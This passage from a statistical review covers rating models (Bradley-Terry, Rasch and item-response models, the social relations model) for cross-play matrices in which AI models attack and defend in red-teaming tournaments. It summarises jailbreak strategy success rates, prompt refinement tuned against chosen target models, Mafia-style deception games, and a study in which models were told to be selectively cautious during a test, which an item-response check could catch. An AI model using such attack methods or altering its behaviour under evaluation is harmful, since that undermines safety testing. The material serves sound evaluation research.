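The single-rating model has n quantities to estimate, including μ, and the two-rating model has n − 1 more. If one rating per model is enough and there is plenty of data, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) gives theorems of this type for Bradley-Terry. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of test to check whether negotiation results varied more in some scenarios than in others. Their statistic was 1,507.9 with two degrees of freedom, where anything above 6 is significant at the 5% level.

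The matrix from Jain and colleagues gives strong evidence against a single rating per model only when self-attacks are included. The six cells between different models give a test value of about 4.0 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ .14), which is not enough to reject a single rating. Adding the three self-attack cells raises the value to about 17 (p ≈ .0002). With a single rating, a model's strength cancels when it attacks itself, so every self-attack should succeed equally often, but the actual rates ranged from 6.7% to 22.9%.

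The second result is weaker evidence than its p-value indicates, because the 105 battles in each cell came from only 21 scenarios and so were not independent, and because models may do unusually well or badly against their own copies. The first result does not show that one rating is enough, either, because a test with three models and 62 successful attacks has little power.

### Perfect records and disconnected tables

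Maximum likelihood can't give finite ratings when a player has a perfect record. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the example of a player who wins all five games against another. If the chance of winning each game is p, the likelihood is proportional to p⁵, which is highest at p = 1. That corresponds to an infinite gap in ratings and no chance of the loser ever winning.

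The ratings are all finite if and only if, for any two players, a chain of wins leads from each to the other. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957, and *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) restates it. A player with no wins breaks the condition. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use the graph of wins to work out what can still be inferred from the results when some ratings are infinite.

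In the two-rating model, an attacker that never succeeds gets a rating of minus infinity, and a defender that nobody breaks gets a rating of plus infinity. Both are likely in red teaming, where many attacks fail. The table can also split into separate parts. Suppose one company's models, A and B, attack only another company's models, C and D, which attack only A and B. The results can show whether A attacks better than B, but not whether A attacks better than C, because no defender has faced both A and C. A single-rating fit would compare A and C, but only by assuming that A's record as a defender indicates its skill as an attacker.

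The usual solution is a prior, an assumption that extreme ratings are unlikely. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) shows that one such prior is equivalent to giving every player two fictitious games, one won and one lost. Plomecka and colleagues schedule Game Arena matches using a fit that subtracts a penalty, half the sum of the squared strengths, from the log-likelihood. The penalty pulls every rating towards zero and keeps it finite, even if the table is disconnected or some records are perfect. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that these approaches are closely related because the most probable ratings under a prior also maximise a penalised likelihood.

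A prior has the most influence when there is little data. If researchers add one fictitious win for each side, a 5–0 record becomes 6–1, and the estimated chance of winning is 86%. A 500–0 record becomes 501–1, or 99.8%. But if the table is disconnected, the prior alone determines how the separate parts compare, no matter how many attempts each cell contains. The ranking looks complete, but the data provide no basis for comparing A and C as attackers.

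### Ratings in use

In 2024, LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* used separate ratings for people and models. In its first game, players tried to make a model say a particular forbidden word. The rating system, called Extended Elo, assumes that

logit P(player wins) = player's strength − model's strength − prompt's strength.

People only attack and models only defend, so each needs one rating. Each prompt also has its own rating, which separates the task's difficulty from the model's resistance. For 20 models and 50 prompts, this method needs 70 ratings, while treating every model-prompt combination as a separate opponent would need 1,000. LMSYS updates the ratings after each game, as in ordinary Elo, so they depend on the order of play.

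*The Token Games* shows what can happen when the same models take both roles. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 models, which took turns setting and solving programming puzzles. The setter resembles an attacker, because it tries to make the solver fail. It must also supply a correct solution of its own. If that solution is wrong, the solver gets the point. If the puzzle is valid and the solver fails, the setter gets the point, and if the solver succeeds, the round is a draw. The researchers fitted one Elo rating to the results of whole duels and also reported how well each model did in each role:

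| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as setter | Duel Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% (1st) | 60.4% (1st) | 1746 (1st) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% (15th) | 1.8% (16th) | 1000 (11th) |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% (5th) | 9.5% (12th) | 739 (14th) |

GPT-5.5 with low reasoning effort had a higher win rate than Haiku in both roles but finished 261 points behind it. No weighting of the two win rates can produce that order. The rankings differ because a setter's win rate treats draws and losses alike. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong solution to 474 of its own 714 puzzles and lost a point each time, while Haiku did so only 23 times. Haiku's puzzles were usually valid but easy, so most of its rounds as setter were draws.

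Setters' wrong solutions accounted for 63% of the tournament's points, which went to solvers who had not solved anything. Perhaps as a result, the duel ratings put the models in almost the same order as separate Elo ratings for setting puzzles, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. The single rating is far from an even mixture of the two skills because the scoring rules give much more weight to setting.

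Henniger and Poesia also fitted a version of the two-rating model to individual rounds. They gave each AI model one effect as a setter and another as a solver, and added a term for pairs from the same developer. Sharing a developer changed the odds by a factor of only 1.03, which is well within chance.

A single rating can also mislead when agents have unequal numbers of turns in each role. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), coding agents met in a round robin as Red, which supplied tasks, and Blue, which tried to solve them. Each agent had fifteen turns in each role per match, but in 281 of the 1,500 turns Red had no task available and Blue won automatically. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry ratings with and without those turns. Including them penalises agents for failing to supply tasks, but excluding them gives those agents fewer turns as Red, the harder role, in which even the best agent won only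 27.3% of the time. If those turns are excluded and the model has no role constant, an agent could therefore gain rating points by supplying fewer tasks.

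## What do item-response models add?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychometricians developed for exams. Each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty, which together determine the chance of a correct answer. In a cross-play matrix, attackers can be treated as test-takers and defenders as questions, so that breaking a defender counts as a correct answer and the defender's skill is the question's difficulty. The simplest of these models, the Rasch model, is the two-rating Bradley-Terry model. Richer models also let defenders differ in how sharply they separate strong attackers from weak ones, and in how often they fail against an attacker with no skill.

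### The Rasch model as a contest

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* derives a Bradley-Terry comparison between two students from the Rasch model. The comparison uses only the questions that exactly one of them passes, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Attackers can be compared the same way. In the four-model example, A breaks C 50% of the time and B breaks C 27% of the time. If each attacks C once, the chance that only A succeeds is .37 and the chance that only B succeeds is .13, a ratio of 2.7. Against D, a much weaker defender, the chances are .24 and .09, and the ratio is again 2.7, or one logit. If the Rasch model holds, every defender gives the same comparison between two attackers, apart from chance variation. Psychometricians call this property specific objectivity, and the richer models lack it.

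### Discrimination

Some exam questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. A discrimination parameter s, or slope, describes this for each defender:

logit P(i breaks j) = s(j) × [a(i) − d(j)].

The Rasch model is the special case in which every defender has the same slope. A defender with a steep slope goes from nearly always resisting to nearly always failing over a narrow range of attack skill. The attacker's skill makes less difference against a defender with a shallow slope.

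Suppose defenders X and Y both have a defence skill of 1, but X has a slope of 0.5 and Y has a slope of 2. These are their failure rates against five attackers:

| Attack skill | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (slope 0.5) | .27 | .38 | .50 | .62 | .73 |
| Y (slope 2) | .02 | .12 | .50 | .88 | .98 |

Defenders X and Y both fail 50% of the time on average, but Y is much safer against the two weakest attackers and X is much safer against the two strongest. Neither is better in general, because adding another strong attacker to the pool would put X ahead on average and adding another weak one would put Y ahead.

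The order of the attackers is the same in both rows because a more skilled attacker does better against every defender whose slope is positive. But slopes can change the *estimated* order, because the fit weights each success by the defender's slope. Suppose P and Q each attack X and Y 100 times. P breaks X 70 times and Y 40 times, while Q breaks X 40 times and Y 60 times. P has 110 successes and Q has 100, so the Rasch model ranks P higher. With the slopes above, the weighted totals are 115 for P and 140 for Q, so Q ranks higher. *Position* (2025) makes a similar point about AI benchmarks, that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on questions with different slopes. P still caused more failures than Q, which may matter more to someone estimating harm.

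Slopes also show which matchups are worth running. One attempt carries an amount of information about the attacker's skill equal to

s² × p × (1 − p),

where p is the chance of success. For an attacker with a skill of 1, an attempt on Y is worth sixteen attempts on X. For an attacker with a skill of −2, X is the more useful opponent, because Y almost never fails. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used this formula to choose prompts for testing models one at a time, updating the ability estimate after each response. About ten prompts were enough to put models in nearly the same order as each of three full benchmarks did (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94), at 1–3% of the cost.

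The Rasch model treats attackers and defenders alike, but a researcher who adds slopes has to decide which side gets them. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, fitted a separate capability curve for each target. If attackers have different slopes, their true order can depend on the defender. For example, two attackers with a skill of 1 and slopes of 2 and 0.5 succeed 88% and 62% of the time against a defender with a skill of 0, but 12% and 38% of the time against a defender with a skill of 2. The Rasch model cannot represent this *rank reversal*.

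### Floors

On a four-option exam question, someone who knows nothing still has a 25% chance of being right. Item-response models account for this with a floor c:

P(i breaks j) = c(j) + [1 − c(j)] × p,

where p is the chance that the Rasch or discrimination model would give.

A cross-play matrix can have a floor for two reasons. The defender may sometimes fail without any real attack, for instance by leaking a secret in response to an ordinary question. Or the judge may report successes that did not happen, as one classifier did when it counted Llama-3's refusals as harmful responses. The fitted floor has the same form in both cases, so one has to read the responses to tell which caused it.

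Ignoring a floor makes attackers look more alike than they are. Suppose a defender has a floor of 10%, and two attackers break it 12% and 20% of the time. Their logits differ by 0.6. After removing the floor, their success rates are 2.2% and 11.1%, and the logits differ by 1.7. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the floor. If the true floor were 11.5%, the weaker attacker would have almost no successes beyond it, and the gap would be much larger. Estimating a floor also requires some very weak attackers. If every attacker in the pool succeeds at least 40% of the time, many different floors will fit about equally well.

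### How many parameters the table can support

With ten models and no self-attacks, a cross-play matrix has 90 cells. The Rasch model has 19 free parameters. Giving each defender its own slope raises this to 28 instead of 29, because doubling every slope and halving every skill leaves the predictions unchanged. A separate floor for each defender adds ten more.

| AI models | Cells | Rasch | With slopes | With slopes and floors |
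|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 90 | 19 | 28 | 38 |
| 20 | 380 | 39 | 58 | 78 |

With three models, adding slopes requires more parameters than there are cells. With ten, there are 28 parameters for 90 cells, but each defender meets only nine attackers, so its slope depends on nine success rates. More attempts per cell make those rates more precise but don't add attackers.

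### Why held-out cells should decide

The Rasch model is a special case of the model with slopes, so adding slopes can never make the best fit worse. Some of the improvement will come from fitting noise or quirks of particular pairs that are unrelated to slopes. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that defenders differ in discrimination.

A stricter test is to hide some cells, fit each model to the rest, and predict the hidden ones. With 90 cells, a researcher could split them into ten groups of nine and hide each group in turn. Hiding whole cells matters because any attempts left in a cell would reveal how that pair behaves, so the test would not show whether the ratings predict a new pairing.

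Two common measures of error are the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, and log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result. Lower is better for both.

AIC and BIC are quicker alternatives that penalise a fit for each extra parameter, but they can mislead in small samples. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared item-response models on data from nine reference models, as many as the attackers each defender meets in a ten-model matrix. The researchers hid 10% of the cells. In three of four categories, the richer models had a better BIC than the Rasch model but predicted the hidden cells worse. In the fourth, the version with a floor predicted best.

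### What safety data show

Recent studies of safety benchmarks mostly treat the defending models as test-takers and fixed prompts, rather than opposing models, as the questions. A safe response counts as a pass. These studies have far more questions than a cross-play matrix has opponents, so slopes are easier to estimate from their data.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest such study, with 192 models, eight benchmarks and 5,067 usable prompts. Slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and letting them vary improved the fit on all eight according to likelihood-ratio tests and AIC. BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, was better for the equal-slope Rasch model on seven. The researchers let slopes vary anyway, partly because they needed them to select informative prompts. Adding a floor improved AIC only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and never improved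 BIC. The researchers suggest that a lenient judge may explain the HarmBench result. Since passing means resisting here, the floor would be a minimum rate of apparently safe responses, which in a cross-play matrix would be a ceiling on attack success.

Individual slopes were unreliable even with so many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, found the 25 prompts with the steepest slopes in one half, and re-estimated those slopes in the other. The prompts kept only 38% of their original steepness on HarmBench and 28% on another benchmark, AdvBench. Using a prior raised these figures to 76% and 68%. Each half contained dozens of models, so a prior would be even more important for slopes estimated from nine attackers.

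Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested several models on HarmBench results for 81 AI models and 398 prompts. They ran the test five times, hiding a fifth of the responses each time. On the hidden responses, the Rasch model had a log-loss of 0.330 and a model with slopes and floors had 0.322. Always predicting the overall pass rate of 67% would give about 0.63. The model with slopes alone did much worse than the other two, at 0.470, but it also fitted the visible responses worse than the Rasch model. That is impossible at the best fit, so the estimation must have gone wrong, and the result is poor evidence against slopes.

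The biggest improvement came from giving each AI model more than one ability. Stewart and colleagues estimated separate abilities for direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. This cut the Rasch model's log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, and adding slopes reduced it only slightly more, to 0.258. For ranking attackers or defenders, separate ratings for different kinds of goals may be more useful than slopes. Stewart and colleagues also tested for prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal estimated ability performed differently. They found 13 when they used a single ability, but only one when they matched abilities within each of the three kinds of request.

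Choosing between a Rasch model and one with varying slopes often makes little difference to a ranking. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), AIC and BIC both strongly favoured varying slopes, which ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.977. In an example in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019), the slopes were all similar and the correlation was 1 to the precision given. Cross-validation showed a slight advantage for varying slopes, not much larger than its standard error, so the tutorial kept the simpler model.

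*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that ability estimates could separate models that looked almost equally safe. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this separation comes from the logit scale, not from the slopes, because safety rates of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 logits apart. The higher rate corresponds to a single unsafe response in 1,000, so one more would lower its logit by about 0.7.

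An item-response fit can also reveal results that don't fit a model's estimated ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during a test, either throughout or only on some prompts. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of normal models, this check caught about nine in ten cases of selective caution but only 35% of cases where the model was cautious throughout, because uniform caution looks like higher ability. In a cross-play matrix, the same check could flag a defender that resists the best attackers but fails against the worst.

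### Mini-Mafia: a third player sets the slope

Costa and Vicente used a formula of this kind for their version of Mafia, which they call Mini-Mafia. After the first night, three players remain: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing. They talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually vote against each other, so the villager decides. The formula is

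logit P(mafioso wins) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is the villager's skill at detecting deception. The mafioso corresponds to the attacker and the detective to the defender, while the villager supplies the slope.

The formula follows from assuming that only the gap between m and d matters, that a gap of zero gives even odds, and that swapping the two skills reverses the odds. The logit is then roughly proportional to the gap when the gap is small, and the constant of proportionality depends on the villager. Costa and Vicente describe the formula as an approximation that must be incomplete for large gaps.

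As in the two-rating model, adding a constant to every m and every d doesn't change the predictions. Multiplying every m and d by a positive constant and dividing every v by the same constant doesn't change them either. Ten models have thirty parameters, so 28 are free after accounting for these two changes.

A high v helps the villager's side only when the detective argues better than the mafioso, because a more responsive villager is more likely to arrest whichever of the two argues worse. When DeepSeek V3.1 played both mafioso and villager, the town won 70% of games with DeepSeek as detective but only 17% with Llama 3.1 8B. A villager voting at random would have won about 50% of the games with Llama as detective.

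The results also show how much villagers can differ. With Grok 3 Mini as both mafioso and villager, the town won 97% of games when Claude Opus 4.1 was the detective and 28% when Llama was. With Mistral 7B in both roles, the town won 66% and 26%. These gaps are 4.4 and 1.7 logits. The mafioso's skill cancels out when we compare two detectives, so under the formula, Grok's v is about 2.6 times Mistral's.

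Costa and Vicente tested ten models in each of three roles, with one of five models filling the other two. This gives 150 combinations, but the five in which one model plays all three roles are each counted three times, so there are 140 distinct configurations. Each was played 100 times, for a total of 14,000 games.

On configurations left out of the fit, the formula's Brier score was 76.6% lower than a constant guess's. The constant guess scored 0.0312, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points in the mafioso's win rate. The formula's typical error was about 9 points, and chance alone would produce 4 or 5 with 100 games per configuration. Beating a constant guess shows that the skills carry over to new combinations, but not that multiplying by v works better than adding a term for the villager.

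The formula fit worst where it predicted that the mafioso would win most often. A larger concern is that 860 of the 1,000 ways to assign ten models to the three roles were never played. One model always filled two of the roles, so the untested combinations include all 720 in which the three players are different models.

Costa and Vicente also ranked the models in each role by standardising their win rates against each set of opponents and averaging the results. These rankings closely matched the ones from the formula:

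| Model | Mafioso | Detective | Villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Many models with neighbouring ranks are too close to separate, including the top five detectives and the bottom six villagers. But Grok clearly leads as a villager. It voted for the mafioso 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

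The rankings also depend on the conditions of play. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of 12 words, the new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the originals. Mafiosos won 41% of games when they spoke last, compared with 35% overall. Adding a constant to the formula can account for an effect like that of speaking order, as Costa and Vicente propose for the small advantage that some player names gave. But if a new prompt reorders the models, their skills have to be estimated again.

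## How much of the matrix depends on particular pairs?

The rating models described so far give each attacker and each defender a few numbers that apply against every opponent. Some matchups may not fit those numbers, because an attacker may exploit a weakness that only one defender has, or a defender may have trained on one attacker's methods. A *pair effect* is the part of a cell's value that is not due to attack skill, defence skill or sampling noise. The larger the pair effects, the less reliably a model's rating predicts its results against a particular opponent.

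### Measuring pair effects

The table from Amazon's third tournament makes a good example because it has no gaps and each cell contains 200 conversations. If attackers and defenders differed only in general strength, and strengths added up in percentage points, each cell would equal

row average + column average − overall average.

Attacker 3 succeeded 19.1% of the time on average, Defender 3 failed 25.0% of the time, and the overall average was 26.8%, so the expected rate for this pair is 17.3%. The actual rate was 36.0%, which leaves a residual of 18.7 points. These are the residuals for the whole table, in percentage points:

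| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | +16.5 | −18.4 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +1.6 | +1.6 | −6.8 | −6.6 | +10.4 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −8.4 | +18.7 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| 4 | −1.8 | −6.3 | +7.3 | +7.0 | −6.0 |
| 5 | +2.3 | −3.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +2.6 |

The largest residual has a mundane cause: most of Attacker 3's wins over Defender 3 were crashes that the scoring counted as successful attacks.

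Dividing the sum of the squared residuals by 16 gives a variance of 94.9, or a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The divisor is 16 instead of 25 because the residuals in each row and column must add up to zero, so only 4 × 4 = 16 of the 25 residuals are free to vary.

Part of this variance is sampling noise. A success rate p based on n independent attempts has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. At a 20% success rate and 120 attempts, the standard error is

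√(0.2 × 0.8 / 120) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. Two attackers with the same true rate of 20% would then differ by more than 10 points about one time in twenty. The Amazon cells have more attempts, and their sampling variance averages 7.3. Subtracting this from 94.9 leaves 87.6, so the pair effects have a standard deviation of about 9.4 points.

When the diagonal is empty, row and column averages are biased, so researchers have to fit the row and column effects by least squares. With n models, the fit leaves n² − 3n + 1 residual degrees of freedom. That is 71 for ten models but only one for three, which is too few to estimate a variance.

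### Percentages create false pair effects

The four-model example has no pair effects, but an additive fit to its percentages would still leave residuals that look like pair effects, because the same difference in model strength changes a percentage less near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

Repeating the calculation on the logit scale avoids this problem. Adding half a success and half a failure to every cell gives a finite logit even to the one Amazon cell with no successes. The table below shows how much of the variance between cells comes from each source on the two scales:

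| Scale | Attackers | Defenders | Pairs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 53% | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Logits | 38% | 37% | 21% | 4% |

Pair effects are still present on the logit scale, so the floor at 0% does not explain all of them. Their standard deviation is about 0.86 logits, compared with 1.16 for attack skill and 1.14 for defence skill. The noise estimate is less reliable for logits than for percentages, because more than half of it comes from the single cell with no successes.

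### The social relations model

Psychologists face the same problem when everyone in a group rates everyone else. Kenny (2021) recounts that he and Larry La Voie developed the *social relations model* for such data in the late 1970s. Gill and Swartz (2005), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dyadic Data*, write person i's response to person j on occasion k as

y(i,j,k) = μ + α(i) + β(j) + γ(i,j) + ε(i,j,k).

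If the responses measure liking, the actor effect α(i) is how much i tends to like people, and the partner effect β(j) is how much people tend to like j. The relationship effect γ(i,j) is how much more or less i likes j than those two tendencies predict, μ is the overall mean, and ε is noise. In a cross-play matrix on the logit scale, α is attack skill, β is defence skill with the sign reversed, and γ is the pair effect.

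With m people, the model has m² + m + 1 effects, counting μ. For ten AI models that makes 111 unknowns, but the matrix has only 90 cells. The social relations model therefore treats the effects as random draws from a population, and researchers estimate how much each kind of effect varies. According to Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle in *TripleR*, raters account for about 10–20% of the variance in studies of liking, the people they rate for about the same, and unique relationships for 30–40%. In the Amazon table, by contrast, pairs matter less than either role.

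The model also includes two correlations. One is between a person's actor and partner effects. In a cross-play matrix, it measures whether good attackers are also good defenders. The other, *dyadic reciprocity*, is between the two relationship effects in a pair, γ(i,j) and γ(j,i). For liking, it is positive, so people who especially like someone tend to be especially liked by that person. It ranges from .26 among people who have just met to .61 among long-term acquaintances.

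In a cross-play matrix, reciprocity would be positive if two models tended to be both unusually good or both unusually bad at breaking each other. It would be negative if j tended to be unusually bad at breaking i when i was unusually good at breaking j. Reciprocity matters for two-legged comparisons because pair effects add γ(i,j) − γ(j,i) to the difference in total skill that these comparisons measure.

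If the pair effects have variance σ² and reciprocity ρ, the difference between the two effects in a pair has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The effects cancel when ρ is 1, and the variance of their difference rises to 2σ² when ρ is 0 and 4σ² when ρ is −1. Pair effects therefore distort head-to-head results most when reciprocity is negative, and can then even produce cycles.

Computing this correlation requires a round robin in which the same models both attack and defend. The Amazon table can't be used because no team played both roles.

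### Why cells need repeated measurements

If researchers measure each cell only once, they observe only the sum of γ and ε and can't separate them. As Schönbrodt and colleagues explain, the estimate of relationship variance then includes all the error variance. They separate the two variances by using several measures of the same thing.

A success rate based on many attempts already contains repeated measurements, so the binomial formula can estimate its noise. But the formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful for the matrix from Jain and colleagues, where each cell includes five battles per scenario. If outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, a cell's sampling variance would be three times the binomial estimate, and subtracting that estimate would leave noise that looked like pair effects.

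Researchers can avoid relying on the formula by splitting the scenarios into two halves and calculating a separate table of residuals for each. They multiply each cell's two residuals, add up the products, and divide by the usual number of free residuals. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so it averages out, and the result estimates the variance of the pair effects. The halves need different scenarios because otherwise an attacker that happens to do well against one defender in a single scenario will do well in both halves, and this will look like a general pair effect.

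More attempts don't remove the judge's consistent errors. If a judge scores one defender's refusals of a particular attacker as successful attacks, the error repeats in every scenario and looks like a pair effect. *Interrater Reliability for Interdependent Social Network Data* extends the social relations model with effects for the raters who score the interactions, and for combinations of raters with actors, partners and relationships. The same approach would work for a cross-play matrix if several judges scored the same conversations.

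Missing cells bias relationship variance in the opposite direction, making it too low. This happens because the TripleR software fills each gap with the average of its row and column means, which assumes that the missing pair has no relationship effect. In simulations with up to 20% of cells missing at random, Schönbrodt and colleagues found that the bias was small, but they still advise having no more than one missing value in a group of four. Subtracting the noise can also make an estimated variance negative, in which case researchers usually report zero.

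### Finding shared patterns in the residuals

Residuals may reflect many unrelated quirks or one pattern that several pairs share. A *singular value decomposition* can help to tell which. It writes the table of residuals as a sum of patterns:

r(i,j) = s₁ u₁(i) v₁(j) + s₂ u₂(i) v₂(j) + …

Each pattern gives every attacker a score u and every defender a score v. An attacker does better than expected against defenders whose scores have the same sign as its own, and worse against the others. A pattern of size s contributes s² to the sum of the squared residuals. The patterns come in order of size.

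In the Amazon table on the logit scale, the largest pattern accounts for about 87% of the squared residuals:

| Team number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's score | 0.63 | 0.44 | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| Defender's score | 0.05 | 0.82 | −0.49 | −0.23 | −0.15 |

Defender 2 has by far the largest score. Attackers 1 and 2, the two strongest, broke it more often than expected, and the three weaker ones less often. A steep slope in an item-response model would produce this pattern, so one extra number for Defender 2 could replace several pair effects. Defender 3 shows the opposite pattern, partly because its crashes gave even weak attackers some successes.

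The largest pattern in a table this small would contain more than half of the squared residuals even if they were pure noise, so the 87% is weaker evidence than it seems. A stricter check is whether the same pattern appears in two separate sets of scenarios. A round robin also has an empty diagonal, which researchers must fill before they can do the calculation. Setting those residuals to zero is simple but makes the patterns look slightly weaker than they are.

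### Pair effects between training checkpoints

Pahwa and colleagues studied hidden weaknesses in software patches by training a group of attackers and a group of defenders against each other. They saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training and matched attackers from each stage against defenders from each stage. Each cell of the matrix records how often the defender missed the weakness in 120 patches that had passed the automatic checks.

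Most of the variation followed general skill. Average miss rates had a range of 31 percentage points across defenders and 33 across attackers. Later defenders missed about 5% of earlier attackers' patches, while earlier defenders missed about 38% of later attackers' patches. Defenders missed about 14% of patches from attackers at the same stage.

The residual variance was six times the sampling variance. Pahwa and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the sampling variance before comparing the two. If they didn't, the remaining variance is five times the sampling variance. At an average miss rate of about 20%, either ratio implies a standard deviation of 8 or 9 percentage points. They say the result suggests specialisation but give no significance test, because they fitted the additive model to probabilities, where floor effects alone can create residuals.

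A hypothetical table with no pair effects shows how much the floor could matter. In it, six attackers and six defenders improve by half a logit at each stage, and the miss rate is 14% when opponents come from the same stage. The averages then span 0.32 in each role, and the cells on the two sides of the diagonal average 6% and 35%, all close to the reported figures. An additive fit to these probabilities would leave a residual variance 3.4 times the sampling variance, or 4.4 times once sampling noise is added. The floor could therefore explain more than half of the sixfold figure, leaving pair effects of perhaps 4 or 5 percentage points. Fitting the model to logits would show how much of the residual comes from the floor.

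Pahwa and colleagues also considered counting how many pairs of defenders cross, meaning that each does better than the other against at least one attacker. They rejected this measure because noise makes almost every pair cross. When they shuffled the data to remove any real structure, an average of 14.0 of the 15 pairs still crossed, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The real count was no different, so it can't show whether there are pair effects. If two equally good defenders face six attackers, they avoid crossing only if one of them does better against all six, which has about a 3% chance of happening. The paper does not directly state the number of defenders, but 15 pairs implies six.

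Every checkpoint was a small set of trained adjustments to the same frozen base model. The checkpoints probably resemble one another more than models from different developers do, so the size of their pair effects may not carry over to an ordinary round robin. The attackers and defenders were also separate groups, so the matrix can't show whether pair effects are reciprocal.

### A wide range is not a pair effect

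*RedTWIZ* breaks down one team's results in Amazon's second tournament by attack strategy and defender. A strategy called Red-DAT succeeded in 8.3% of 12 attempts against one defender, 28.5% of 49 against another and 66.7% of 48 against a third. The team's other strategies together succeeded 16%, 22% and 66% of the time against the same three defenders, so most of Red-DAT's range reflects how strong the defenders were in general rather than particular pairings. The 8.3% is also based on a single success in 12 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 38%.

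Two other strategies give better evidence of pair effects. Against one defender, Code Translation succeeded 63% of the time and Utility Coding Exploit 16.7%. Against another, the rates were 16.2% and 21.8%. Code Translation's advantage fell by about 2.5 logits from the first defender to the second, with a standard error of about 0.7. But these two defenders give the most extreme contrast between the strategies, so the change probably overstates the typical pair effect.

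The team's software also chose which strategies to use based on earlier results, so the number of attempts per cell ranged from zero to 127. This can exaggerate the differences, because the software drops a strategy that has bad luck early and its measured rate stays too low. A strategy that has good luck gets more attempts, which bring its rate back towards its true value. A fixed number of attempts per cell avoids this bias.

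### What might cause pair effects?

Uneven safety training is one likely cause. The tournament's defenders all started from the same base system, so differences in their weaknesses must come from how the teams trained them. *RedTWIZ* also reports a rank reversal on public models. One set of attacks, which sought harmful code, succeeded 77.5% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro and 57.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, while another set, which sought harmful explanations, succeeded 44.5% of the time against Nova Pro and 85.0% against Llama. Any attacker that concentrated on code would do unusually well against Nova Pro, so the residuals of such attackers should show a shared pattern. Rating the models separately for each kind of goal would explain much of the pair effect as ordinary skill.

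Attackers may also tune their methods to one defender. The *RedTWIZ* team used a program to refine attack prompts against a chosen target. When the team changed the target from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate against Claude rose from 12.4% to 26.0%, while the rate against Llama fell from 73.7% to 71.7%. The rate against Nova Pro, which was not the target in either case, rose from 52.7% to 63.9%, so some of the gain was not specific to Claude. The team had also changed the model that scored the prompts, so the new target may not explain the whole difference.

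Defenders can also adapt to particular attackers. In a jailbreaking version of their experiment, Pahwa and colleagues trained a filter alongside an attacker. That attacker's prompts succeeded 27.8% of the time against an outside filter, WildGuard, and 9.3% of the time against the trained filter. Test prompts from other sources succeeded 8.9% of the time against WildGuard and 4.6% against the trained filter. The trained filter's advantage over WildGuard was about 1.3 logits against the attacker it trained with and 0.7 against the other prompts. This comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different judges and counted success differently.

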